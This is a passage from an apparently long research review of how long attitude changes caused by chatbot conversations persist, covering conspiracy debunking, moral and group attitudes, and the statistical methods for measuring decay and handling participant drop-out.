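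The comparison is reasonable but imperfect. Participants in both studies were British adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and they rated three statements about a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. But the 2026 conversations were longer, with a median of 14 minutes against an average of nine in 2025, and the models were mostly newer. The AI in 2026 also always relied on information, while the researchers in 2025 randomly assigned it one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. An effect produced by many facts might fade at a different rate from one produced by a story. Drawing a decay curve through the two results would therefore require further assumptions.

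Researchers also debrief participants, which political campaigns don't do. In the 2025 British experiment, they did this right after participants gave their second rating. People who have just learned the purpose of a conversation may discount what they heard in it, so effects could last longer outside a study. These experiments don't measure how much difference debriefing makes, because they had no group without it.

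It is also unclear how much of the immediate effect was persuasion. Some participants may have raised their rating to be polite, or because they guessed what the researchers wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this can't easily explain effects that last for months. That is a good argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that faded. If some of those 11 points were politeness, the conversations persuaded people less than the immediate ratings suggested, but the persuasion lasted somewhat better. For example, if 3 of the original 12.9 points had been politeness, the real persuasion would have been 9.9 points, and its retention would be 19% instead of 14%.

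## Do changes in factual beliefs, moral views and feelings about groups last longer?

Some changes have lasted much longer than others. People who had discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot for eight minutes doubted it about as much two months later as they had straight afterwards. In another experiment, only about a tenth of the warmth that Democrats gained towards Republicans was left after a week. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so it isn't clear whether the first change lasted longer because it was a change in factual belief rather than feeling.

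### Conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised each theory in a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone whose rating was below 50 and randomly assigned 60% of the rest to discuss the theory with the model, which was given their evidence and instructed to talk them out of the theory. The other 40% chatted with the model about a neutral topic.

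The debunking conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral chat (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). This is a large effect, but most people still leaned towards their theory afterwards. Ratings fell below 50 for 27% of people after the debunking conversation and 2% after the neutral chat.

The researchers asked the same question again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change at either point. They estimated the change over two months at 0.03 points (CI −2.24 to 2.31). If the control group's beliefs also stayed the same, at least 86% of the effect remained, a much larger share than in any of the political follow-ups.

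About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up. When the researchers assumed that all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect was 12.7 points (CI 9.5 to 15.9), or 76% of its original size. If everyone else had kept the whole effect, the result would have been about 14.4 points. Those who completed the follow-up may therefore have lost a little of the effect, but the confidence interval includes 14.4.

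This evidence comes from one experiment. The researchers ran a second, larger experiment and found an immediate effect of 12.3 points, but they didn't measure whether it lasted. They also discovered problems in their published data. According to Meagan Phelan's summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes the journal *Science*, they had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and an error in merging code had added extra rows. *Science* issued an expression of concern. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers say a reanalysis upheld their findings.

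In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data. The experiment with the follow-up now has 748 participants, down from about 760 in the original paper. The summary published with the data still describes the effect as lasting two months. The correction probably changed the results little, but the retention figures above come from the original analysis.

In later experiments on the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk, Costello and colleagues contacted participants again after one to two months. But they asked about other conspiracy theories, so the results don't show how much of the original change lasted.

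The results for these other theories were mixed. After a second attempt on Trump's life, 270 people from the first experiment answered questions about it. The odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever know the truth were about half as high in the debunking group as in the control groups. A month after the Kirk conversations, 872 people answered questions about a shooting and arson attack at a church in Michigan, and the groups differed by 0.5 points (CI −3.3 to 2.4, where positive values mean more belief). The debunking group scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as the idea that small secret groups control world events. That gap fell to 2.3 points, and was no longer distinguishable from zero, when the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned.

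They also estimated that 12% of people's changes of belief about Kirk carried over to the church shooting and 19% to the general theories, but these figures come from the same kind of persistence coefficient that Lin and colleagues used in the election study. The original effect may have lasted even though there was no clear effect on the church shooting, because someone could remain convinced that there was no cover-up of Kirk's death and still suspect one in the Michigan shooting.

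Belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories might be especially hard to change because it is often tied to prejudice. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, supported by the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 1,224 people who endorsed at least one of six such theories. One group discussed their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to debunk it. Another chatted about working from home, and a third read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, without any counterarguments. Belief fell substantially in the debunking group compared with the other two, and people who were initially unfavourable towards Jews became more favourable. The ADL describes the reduction in belief as durable, but the study's abstract gives no follow-up result.

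Chatbots can also make people believe conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instructed models to argue for such theories and found that a later correction could reverse the effect. This doesn't show how quickly the effect would fade without a correction, because a belief that one conversation can reverse might still last for months if nobody challenges it. Researchers can't reasonably leave participants misinformed for two months to measure this, so the evidence on duration comes mainly from debunking.

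### Moral judgments

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral acts were on a nine-point scale. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their judgment, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

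The researchers calculated an index of how far ratings had moved in the chatbot's direction, relative to where they started. The index was 0.087 right after the conversations and 0.158 two weeks later, when 47 people returned. The paper's abstract says the effect grew stronger.

Most of that growth also occurred without persuasion. The index for the control scenarios rose from −0.020 to 0.030, so the gap between the two kinds of scenario went only from 0.107 to 0.128. Ratings in the scenarios where the chatbot argued for leniency make the same point:

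| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control scenarios | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Extra fall compared with control | | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The ratings kept falling after the conversation, but the control ratings fell by the same amount. In direct comparisons, the ratings right after the conversation and two weeks later also did not differ significantly.

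A study of about 50 people is too small to establish even that the effect held steady. The reported test result implies a margin of error of about 0.124 either way on the two-week gap of 0.128. The true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.25, or from 4% to 235% of the initial effect. The result for the scenarios where the chatbot argued for strictness is weaker still, because it comes from only 26 people.

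Another potential problem, which more participants wouldn't fix, is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. As in the American election study, if someone gave a careless first rating and corrected it in both later surveys, the change would look like persuasion that didn't fade. The control scenarios don't fully correct for this because they mix high and low first ratings, which can drift in opposite directions. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out.

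Participants also rated how severely they would punish each act. The persuasive chatbot had a modest effect on these ratings at first, but the researchers found no overall effect two weeks later. Persistence thus differed between two closely related moral judgments, measured in the same people after the same conversations, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, studied broader moral principles. They built one chatbot that reasoned from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, and one that reasoned from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. Of 160 people recruited, 124 took part in all three stages and entered the analysis:

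1. They judged 20 moral dilemmas alone.
2. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, and then judged it again.
3. Two weeks after that, they judged the same 20 dilemmas alone.

In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to a better overall outcome, so the two principles conflict. In the other half, the benefits are too small to justify the harm, and the act is wrong under both principles. The researchers compared each person's answers to the two sets to calculate separate deontological and utilitarian scores.

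Each chatbot moved people towards its own principle. The deontological group's deontological score rose from −0.23 to 0.60, then fell to 0.37. The utilitarian group's utilitarian score rose from −0.24 to 0.60, then fell to 0.44. Only the deontological drop was statistically significant, so the researchers concluded that the deontological shift had partly decayed while the utilitarian one remained stable.

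The drops were similar, at 0.23 and 0.16, and two results don't necessarily differ from each other just because only one is significant. Comparing the two groups gives a similar result. The gap between their deontological scores shrank from 0.90 to 0.52, leaving 58% of it (margin of error 18% to 97%), and the gap between their utilitarian scores shrank from 0.94 to 0.77, leaving 82% (42% to 122%). Utilitarian shifts may last longer, but this is unproven.

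This experiment had no group without a persuasive chatbot, so the gaps combine the effects of both chatbots. It also involved far more persuasion than a single short chat, with 20 discussions and about 49 exchanges per person. People judged the same dilemmas at the end, so they may have remembered particular arguments or answers. The results are decent evidence that people's judgments of those 20 cases stayed different for two weeks, but weaker evidence that their general moral outlook did.

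### Feelings about groups

Lira Luttges and colleagues studied five-minute chats between Democrats and a simulated Republican. They found that the effect on warmth fell from 9.75 points on a 0 to 100 scale to 1.03 points (CI −0.41 to 2.47) a week later, when 924 of the 1,104 participants returned. That is 11% of the original effect, or about 25% at the upper end of the confidence interval.

The researchers also report that about 21% of the effect survived, based on participants' ranks rather than their average ratings. Many participants felt so cold towards Republicans that their ratings were bunched near zero, which can make an average misleading. The researchers ranked everyone from coldest to warmest and compared the groups' ranks. With ratings this close together, someone who warms by a point or two overtakes many others, so ranks can reveal small changes that hardly affect the average.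 By ranks, the effect fell from 0.39 SD to 0.08 SD and was still distinguishable from zero.

The ranking method is reasonable, but the researchers had preregistered the comparison of averages as their main analysis. Under both methods, roughly four fifths or more of the effect disappeared within a week. The effects of conversations between humans may not last much longer. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the effects of single conversations between Democrats and Republicans had faded by a three-month follow-up.

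Support for refugees may have lasted better. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of conversation in Britain. One chatbot corrected misconceptions about refugees, one interviewed people about their values, one encouraged empathy, and one led a role play in which participants imagined leaving home or arriving at a border. A control group chatted about cats and dogs.

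Role play had the largest immediate effect. In the experiment with a follow-up, it raised willingness to support refugees by 7.7 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and the difference was 5.9 points two weeks later (CI −0.2 to 12.1). For agreement with policies that help refugees, the difference was 7.6 points at first and 9.6 points two weeks later (CI 0.7 to 18.5). These estimates suggest that 77% and 126% of the initial effects remained, but neither follow-up result was statistically significant after correcting for tests of four kinds of conversation.

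The experiment was too small to show much more. It had 554 participants at the start and 521 at follow-up, divided among six groups, one of which read a leaflet. The researchers estimate that comparing two groups would have required about 200 people in each. They also didn't measure attitudes before the conversation, so that people wouldn't try to be consistent with their earlier answers. This made the estimates less precise, because the researchers couldn't subtract people's starting views.

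None of the conversations detectably changed general perceptions of refugees, such as how warm or trustworthy they seem. Any lasting effect was on people's views about what society should do for refugees, which are not quite the same kind of attitude as Democrats' warmth towards Republicans.

### Intellectual humility

In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, a chatbot taught participants about intellectual humility, or accepting that they might be wrong. It asked them to apply the idea to examples and then to think of situations in their own lives where it would help. Compared with an unrelated conversation of the same length, this raised their scores on a questionnaire by 0.187 points on a seven-point scale, and the effect was the same size two weeks later.

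This study had 400 people at the start and about 346 at follow-up, so it is much more informative than the one in Hong Kong, but it doesn't rule out substantial decay. The confidence interval for the change between the two surveys runs from a loss of about 0.09 points to a gain of about 0.09, so up to half of the effect could have disappeared.

It is also unclear what lasted. The chatbot taught participants what intellectual humility is and why it is valuable, and they then rated their own on a questionnaire. Some may have become humbler, while others may have learned which answers sound humble and remembered them two weeks later. Testing whether people changed their minds more readily when they saw new evidence would help to separate these possibilities.

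### Do factual beliefs last longer?

The table gives the estimated retention for each kind of attitude. Most ranges come from dividing the confidence interval at follow-up by the immediate effect. This calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the immediate effect, so the true ranges are somewhat wider.

| What changed | Delay | People at follow-up | Share of effect left | Range the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
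| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | About 650 | About 100% | 86% to 113% |
| Judgments of immoral acts | 2 weeks | 47 | 120% | 4% to 235% |
| Deontological leaning | 2 weeks | 124 | 58% | 18% to 97% |
| Utilitarian leaning | 2 weeks | 124 | 82% | 42% to 122% |
| Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | 1 week | 924 | 11% | 0% to 25% |
| Willingness to support refugees (role play) | 2 weeks | 521 in six groups | 77% | 0% to 157% |
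| Support for refugee policies (role play) | 2 weeks | 521 in six groups | 126% | 9% to 243% |
| Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | About 346 | 100% | 51% to 149% |

Only the results for conspiracy beliefs and warmth towards Republicans are precise enough to distinguish strong from weak retention, because the other samples are too small. For example, the range for deontological leaning includes both retention of about 40% of the original effect, as with policy shifts after a month, and retention of nearly all of it. We can't tell from these studies whether moral views last as well as conspiracy beliefs or fade like political views.

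Different delays don't explain why changes in conspiracy beliefs lasted better than changes in warmth. Researchers measured conspiracy beliefs after two months and warmth after only a week, which should have favoured warmth. Delay is more of a problem for the studies of moral views and humility, because they lasted only two weeks and nobody knows how much of those effects would have remained after two months.

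Who chose the topic might explain more. Participants in the 2024 conspiracy experiment chose their own theory and explained why they believed it, so the chatbot could respond to their actual reasons. In most of the other experiments, the researchers chose the topic. Participants in the American election experiment also picked what to discuss, but perhaps only a quarter of the effect remained. That estimate is too noisy to be strong evidence that choice doesn't matter.

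The COVID-19 fact-checks used facts to correct factual beliefs, yet most of their effect was gone within one to two months. This is evidence against the idea that changes in factual beliefs generally last longer. The effect may have faded faster because people read a general article instead of discussing their own reasons with a chatbot. If so, persistence depends on the format and not simply on whether the belief is factual.

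Facts also don't guarantee that a change in *policy* views will last. The AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments relied on information, and 14% of their effect remained after five to ten months. By contrast, canvassers in the Miami doorstep conversations asked voters to reflect on their own experiences of being judged, and those voters were still warmer towards transgender people three months later.

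The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that a personalised conversation about a conspiracy theory had an unusually lasting effect in one experiment. To find out whether factual beliefs outlast feelings, researchers would need to change both in the same people and measure both again after the same delay. Lira Luttges and colleagues came close in another of their experiments, in which a ten-minute conversation corrected people's beliefs about the other party's environmental views by 0.39 points on a five-point scale and made them 4.3 points warmer towards that party. They didn't follow up that experiment, and their later one-week survey measured warmth. Asking about beliefs as well would have shown whether people still understood the other party's views after the added warmth had faded.

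## How is persistence measured, and what can the numbers mean?

Researchers measure persistence in two ways, which can give quite different results for the same experiment. They can compare the treatment and control groups again at the follow-up, or they can calculate a persistence coefficient, which tests whether the people whose ratings moved most during the conversation are still the furthest from where they started. After the chatbot conversations about Charlie Kirk's assassination, the group comparison found no clear effect on beliefs about a later church shooting, while the coefficient suggested that 12% of people's change of belief had carried over. The group comparison is better for determining what a chatbot caused, but it needs far more participants.

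### Comparing the groups again

At the follow-up, researchers recalculate the persuasion effect from the new ratings. Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, this comparison is as sound after ten months as on the day of the conversation, provided that drop-out hasn't made the groups systematically different.

The comparison also includes delayed effects, which researchers call sleeper effects. A conversation might not change someone's mind at first but prompt her to read about the subject and change her mind a week later. The conversation contributed to that later change, even though the change isn't what remains of an initial shift.

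Detecting an effect that has shrunk to a third of its size, as reliably as the original, takes about nine times as many participants. People's views also change for unrelated reasons as the weeks pass, which makes the estimates less precise. When Lin and colleagues asked Americans how they would vote, the margin of error on the gap in support for Harris was 1.3 percentage points right after the chat and 2.5 points at the follow-up. Losing 16% of participants would only have widened it to about 1.4 points. Most of the remaining increase probably came from people changing their minds in the ordinary way over weeks of an election campaign. With that much extra variation, detecting a third of the original effect would take nearly 30 times as many participants.

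### Following each person's change

Lin and colleagues preferred the persistence coefficient because, they argue, people whose attitudes didn't shift during the conversation can't show how long a shift lasts, so including them in the comparison only adds noise.

They tested the idea on 400 simulated versions of an experiment with between 500 and 2,000 participants, varying the size of the immediate effect and the share of it that lasted. Some of the effect lasted in every version. The group comparison detected this in 41% of them and the coefficient in 85%.

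The usual test detected the immediate effect in only 83% of the versions, so the coefficient detected what remained of the effect slightly more often than the test detected the immediate effect. This was possible because the coefficient mostly uses differences between individuals within each group and doesn't depend on the difference between the two groups, which was usually smaller in these simulations.

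Random assignment to chatbots doesn't rule out bias in the coefficient, because how much each person was persuaded wasn't random. People whose attitudes moved a lot may differ from people who barely moved in ways that also affect their later answers.

Rearranging the equation makes the problem easier to see. When researchers adjust for the first rating, the persistence coefficient is exactly the same number as b in this equation:

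follow-up rating = a + b × (rating just after the chat) + c × (first rating)

Costello and colleagues used this form in the Kirk study. Here, b is how much the second rating adds to a prediction of the follow-up rating that already uses the first. The second rating would add something even if the chatbot had persuaded nobody, just as two readings from an unreliable bathroom scale predict the next reading better than one does.

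When ratings contain both real changes and careless slips, the coefficient falls between the share of the real changes that lasted and 0.5, the value that slips alone would give. More slips bring it closer to 0.5. Lin and colleagues' estimate of 0.34 for candidate preference is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

Real changes can also have causes other than the chatbot. Lin and colleagues and Costello's team both consider this unlikely because the first two ratings were only minutes apart, but the survey itself could change someone's view. Answering the first questions can make people think about the topic, and they may settle on a firmer view a few minutes later even if the chatbot talks about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Comparing the treatment and control groups removes this effect because it occurs in both.

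In the Kirk study, the coefficient didn't differ significantly between people who had the debunking conversation and people who didn't. Costello and colleagues don't see this as a problem because they expect a change of belief to last about equally well whatever caused it. That is reasonable, but it means the 12% describes changes of belief in general, including those of people no chatbot had tried to persuade. Costello and colleagues call the result "merely suggestive evidence".

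Both teams also multiplied the coefficient by the chatbot's immediate effect to estimate how many points of the effect remained. For candidate preference, this gave 0.82 points (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.38), although the remaining effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the group comparison. The immediate effect comes from random assignment, but the problems with the coefficient still affect the estimate.

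The results can also depend on whether the analysis adjusts for the first rating. In Lin and colleagues' study, dropping the adjustment raises the coefficient for how likely people said they were to vote from 0.39 to 0.55 among Harris supporters and from 0.44 to 0.56 among Trump supporters. The paper nonetheless describes its estimates as virtually identical without the adjustment. Its unadjusted figure for candidate preference, 0.72, is probably a misprint, because the same number and confidence interval appear in a different analysis.

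The coefficient is still worth reporting when a sample is small. A value near zero would be good evidence that most changes had disappeared, since slips would have pushed it up. A higher value shows that people's new ratings tended to last, but only a group comparison can show that the chatbot was responsible.

### Why retention is so uncertain

Retention, calculated from group comparisons, divides one uncertain number by another. The range of 3% to 26% for the AI effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in their 2026 follow-up, for example, comes from treating the immediate effect of 12.9 percentage points as exact and dividing the remaining 1.9 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3) by it:

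- lower end: 0.4 / 12.9 = 3%
- central estimate: 1.9 / 12.9 = 15%
- upper end: 3.3 / 12.9 = 26%

The researchers report 14%, presumably because they divided unrounded figures.

The immediate effect of 12.9 points isn't exact, but that matters little here. If the true effect were 1.5 points higher or lower, the central estimate of retention would only move to 13% or 17%. Uncertainty matters much more when the immediate effect is small. In the American election experiment, the gap in candidate preference was 2.98 points, with a confidence interval from 2.13 to 3.83. Even if researchers knew that exactly one point had remained, retention could be anything from 26% to 47%.

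The ratio becomes meaningless for very small effects, because dividing by a number that might be zero can produce almost any answer. Velez and colleagues ran an eight-week experiment in which a chatbot slipped arguments about universal basic income into ordinary conversations. The arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, with a confidence interval that reached zero.

The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because this effect was so small. That is understandable, but the survey would also have measured the persistence of a second effect, from their single, openly persuasive conversation, which was about ten times as large. We now have no estimate of how long either effect lasted.

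If researchers mostly follow up large immediate effects, published retention figures may be a poor guide to how well small effects last. They may also exaggerate decay, because large measured effects are often inflated by chance, and the follow-up measurement is unlikely to be inflated in the same way. Suppose a conversation moves people by 8 points, but researchers happen to measure 10. If 4 points remain at follow-up and they measure that accurately, they will report 40% retention when the true figure is 50%.

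Researchers can avoid this by committing to a follow-up before they see the immediate results. They can also report the remaining effect in points, with its confidence interval, and treat retention as a range. Lira Luttges and colleagues expected a five-minute chat with a simulated Republican to lose much of its effect, so they designed a follow-up survey, conducted a week after the chat, to "bound how much of it survives". Their data support the claim that at most about a quarter of the added warmth remained much more strongly than the exact figure of 11%.

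### What shape does the decay take?

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, 16% would remain after two months and about 0.01% after ten, which is about a thousandth of a point for an effect of 12.9 points. The 2026 follow-up found that 14% remained, and even the bottom of its range, 3%, is about 300 times what that rate would leave after ten months. Some participants answered after five months instead of ten, but that rate would have left only 1% by then.

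The loss might instead slow down, or part of the effect might never fade. The table shows one curve of each kind. All three start from 40% after a month, and the last two also match the 14% after ten months.

| Time since the conversation | Constant rate | Slowing rate | Lasting floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 81% | 67% | 79% |
| 1 month | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 months | 1% | 19% | 14% |
| 10 months | 0.01% | 14% | 14% |
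| 2 years | Practically 0% | 9% | 14% |

With t as the number of months, the formulas are:

- constant rate: 0.4^t
- slowing rate: (1 + t/0.18)^−0.49
- lasting floor: 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.3^t

The good fit of the last two curves is not evidence for either, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can match almost any two results. The curves differ in whether a small part of the effect is permanent, which is what matters most in the long run.

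The two results also come from different studies and mostly different models, so the effects may have faded differently. Fading at a constant monthly rate could explain the 2026 result if about 82% of the effect remained after one month (0.82¹⁰ ≈ 14%), but nobody surveyed those participants then.

The average effect can fade more slowly over time even if no individual's persuasion does. Suppose half of the immediate effect was politeness that vanished the next day, and the other half was real persuasion that shrank by 20% a month. The total would be 40% of the immediate effect after one month and 5% after ten, which is consistent with the 2026 data.

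Surveying the same people several times should help. In July 2026, before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. The chatbot told a randomly chosen group that social media is good for mental health and gave the rest a balanced account. The researchers then measured the difference between the groups in seven surveys, each with 2,300 to 3,000 respondents.

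| Weeks after the first survey | Effect in SD (95% confidence interval) | Share of the first effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 (0.10 to 0.25) | 100% |
| 3 | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.18) | 58% |
| 5 | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) | 36% |
| 6 | 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.15) | 39% |
| 7 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.17) | 48% |
| 8 | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) | 35% |
| About 9 | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) | 16% |

The effect clearly shrank, but the shape of the decline is uncertain even with seven surveys. The later confidence intervals are all consistent with a steady decline of 16% a week, to 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.04 SD after nine, but also with a drop to 0.07 SD by the third week and no change after that. Halving the margins of error would take about four times as many participants, or roughly 10,000 per survey. The first survey also took place while the chatbot was still trying to persuade participants, so the series doesn't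 show how much of the effect disappeared in the first few days.

### What else can change people's answers?

Some people answer to please the researchers, which probably inflates the immediate effect more than later ones and makes decay look faster than it is. Participants usually have a good idea of what the researchers want at the time, but Costello and colleagues argue that they are unlikely to remember it a month or two later. In Velez and colleagues' main experiment, people rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.55 SD higher than a neutral one on whether it was trying to persuade them. Researchers can reduce the problem by presenting the follow-up as an unrelated opinion poll, as Broockman and Kalla did in Miami. They can also tell a random half of the participants which result they hope for and see whether that changes the answers.

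Repeated surveys can affect attitudes too. Someone asked about basic income every week may start to think about it more, or may remember and repeat her last answer. Velez and colleagues gave every group the same weekly surveys, so any change the surveys caused equally in all groups cancels out. Surveys could still help persuasion last by reminding people of the arguments they heard, which wouldn't happen in ordinary life. To test for this, researchers could survey some randomly chosen participants every week and others only at the end.

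Debriefing can distort measures of persistence even when a study has a control group, because learning that a chatbot was instructed to persuade them matters more to people it has just argued with about immigration than to people it has chatted with about autumn. Debriefing might also make political persuasion look less durable than debunking, because it gives people less reason to doubt a chatbot that was correcting a false belief. Researchers could debrief people after the last survey, if the delay is ethically acceptable. Otherwise, they could debrief a random half immediately and the rest later, which would show how much difference debriefing makes.

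News between surveys is less of a threat because it reaches both groups, but it adds noise and can change the conversation's effect. For example, someone whom a chatbot has just convinced that nuclear power is reliable may react more strongly than other people when a reactor breaks down. Her stronger reaction is a consequence of the conversation, but the result might have been different in a month without a breakdown. Researchers can guard against this by testing many issues and starting groups of participants at different times, so that one event doesn't affect every follow-up.

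People in the control group may talk to chatbots outside the study before the follow-up. In the review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Nai and Vargiu worried that participants' existing chatbot habits might drive part of the effect. Random assignment balances those habits between the groups, but it doesn't stop people from asking ChatGPT about the same issue a month later. If a commercial chatbot persuades people in the control group of the same position, the gap between the groups shrinks, which looks like decay even if the treatment group's attitudes haven't changed since the conversation.

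Velez and colleagues could check for this on their own platform, where conversation logs showed that fewer than 1% of people in the comparison groups had heard the chatbot make the argument it would have made to them in the treatment group. Many people in the treatment group hadn't heard it either. Assignment to that group raised the share who had by only 51 percentage points, so the researchers divided the effect of assignment by the difference in exposure:

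0.034 SD / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This calculation, called a Wald ratio, estimates the effect on people who heard the argument because of the group they were in. It assumes that being in the treatment group changed attitudes only through those conversations. Researchers could make a similar correction for outside chatbots by asking people at the follow-up whether they had discussed the issue with one. But they would have to assume that the outside conversations were about as persuasive as the one in the experiment, so it would be safer to report the uncorrected effect as well.

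## What happens to the results when participants drop out?

Drop-out probably doesn't change the conclusion that most of a chatbot's effect on political views fades within months. It matters more for very small effects, which a slight imbalance in who answers a survey can create or hide. It also matters for the finding that about two fifths of a shift remains after one month, because the main text of the paper reporting it gives no return rate for the follow-up.

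### Who leaves, and when

People who never join a study can't bias the comparison between treatment and control, because researchers assign people to groups only after they join. Their absence does limit whom the results describe. Results from people who will chat with an AI for a few dollars may not apply to people who won't.

Attrition occurs when participants are assigned to a group but leave during the conversation, or finish it and don't respond to the follow-up. It limits whom the result describes. A worse problem, called differential attrition, arises when the treatment drives away different people than the control condition does, because the groups are then no longer alike. For example, a pushy chatbot might lose people who would have finished a control conversation about autumn. Differential attrition can happen during the conversation or afterwards.

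Hopkins, Bailey and Rogers analyzed an experiment with 56,000 Wisconsin voters during the 2008 presidential election. Visits from pro-Obama canvassers made people who seldom vote less likely to answer a later survey. Among those who did answer, canvassing falsely appeared to raise turnout, because the canvassed group had lost more of its infrequent voters. After trying several corrections for the missing answers, the researchers concluded that the visits had almost certainly not increased support for Obama and had possibly reduced it.

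Giving the control group an equally demanding task should help, which is one reason control groups in chatbot studies usually chat too. Coppock, Green and Porter (2026) expected some people to quit rather than watch as many as six videos, so they showed the control group the same number of product advertisements. But they report that this did not solve the problem.

### Why equal return rates aren't enough

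Researchers usually check for differential attrition by comparing return rates between groups. Equal rates are a good sign, but the groups can still lose different kinds of people.

Suppose 100 people argue with a chatbot about nuclear power and another 100 chat with it about autumn. Everyone starts by rating nuclear power at 50. The argument moves people by 10 points, but a month later that effect is gone. Meanwhile, news of a radiation leak has lowered the ratings of 20 easily annoyed people in each group to 30. Everyone else is at 50, including 20 busy people in each group.

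In the treatment group, people who were annoyed by the argument ignore the follow-up, while busy people who had a good argument return for it. In the control group, busy people ignore the follow-up because the first chat bored them.

| | Number in each group | Rating after a month | Treatment group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily annoyed | 20 | 30 | Leave | Return |
| Busy | 20 | 50 | Return | Leave |
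| Everyone else | 60 | 50 | Return | Return |
| Return rate | | | 80% | 80% |
| Average rating of returners | | | 50 | 45 |

The researchers would find a 5-point effect and report that half of the persuasion had lasted, when none of it had. Comparing the returners' starting ratings wouldn't reveal the mistake, because everyone started at 50.

### Repairs and what they assume

Reweighting counts some returners more heavily than others, so that together they resemble the original sample. If people under 40 made up half of the sample but only a quarter of the returners, each younger returner counts double and each older one counts as two thirds of a person. If the remaining effect is 2 points among the younger returners and 6 points among the older ones, reweighting lowers the estimate from 5 points to 4.

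This can change a conclusion, as it did for general conspiracy beliefs in Costello and colleagues' study of the Kirk assassination.

Reweighting assumes that returners and non-returners with the same recorded characteristics would have given similar answers. It also requires some people of every kind to return. In the nuclear example, reweighting by starting rating changes nothing. Even if the researchers had recorded who was easily annoyed, reweighting couldn't have corrected for their absence, because none of them returned in the treatment group.

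Several chatbot teams fill in each missing answer with the rating the person gave before the conversation. This assumes that people who dropped out have gone back to their original views. Lin and colleagues call the assumption "very conservative", and it is a cautious guess about how much persuasion survived. But it doesn't correct for different kinds of people dropping out of each group. In the nuclear example, it cuts the false effect only from 5 points to 4.

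Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, give a range instead of one corrected figure. They assume that the treatment affects returning in one direction only. It may put some people off or bring some people back, but it can't do both. Take two groups of ten, in which six people return from the treatment group and eight from the control group:

- Treatment ratings: 50, 55, 58, 60, 65, 72 (average 60)
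- Control ratings: 30, 40, 45, 50, 54, 57, 60, 64 (average 50)

The apparent effect is 10 points. The calculation then goes like this:

1. Find the surplus in the group with the higher return rate. The rates are 80% and 60%, so the surplus is 20/80, or a quarter of the control returners. That is two people, who would have stayed away if the chatbot had argued with them.
2. Nobody knows which two they are, so suppose they gave the two highest ratings. Without the 60 and the 64, the control average is 46, and the effect is 60 − 46 = 14 points.
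3. Now suppose they gave the two lowest ratings instead. Without the 30 and the 40, the control average is 55, and the effect is 60 − 55 = 5 points.

The effect is therefore between 5 and 14 points among people who would return whichever group they were assigned to. The bounds don't cover anyone else, and a real analysis would add a margin of error at both ends.

When return rates are equal, there is no surplus to remove and the range shrinks to a single number. That number can be trusted only if the one-direction assumption is true. In the nuclear example it is false, because the argument discouraged annoyed people from returning and brought busy people back. Both Lee bounds would be 5 there, even though the true effect is zero.

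Worst-case bounds require no assumptions about why people left. Researchers fill in every missing treatment rating with 0 and every missing control rating with 100 to get one end of the range, then do the reverse to get the other. On a 0 to 100 scale, the width of the range in points equals the percentage missing from one group plus the percentage missing from the other. In the nuclear example, the range runs from −16 to 24, which includes the true effect but is too wide to be much help.

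A better fix is to choose a random sample of the people who dropped out and try hard to get their answers, with phone calls, a shorter survey and more money. If researchers choose one in four, each answer stands for four missing people. The sample is random because the people who are easiest to reach may not be typical. The method works if nearly everyone chosen answers and the extra attention doesn't change what they say. In the nuclear example, researchers would find that the people missing from the treatment group average 30 and those missing from the control group average 50. Both groups would then average 46, and the false effect would disappear.

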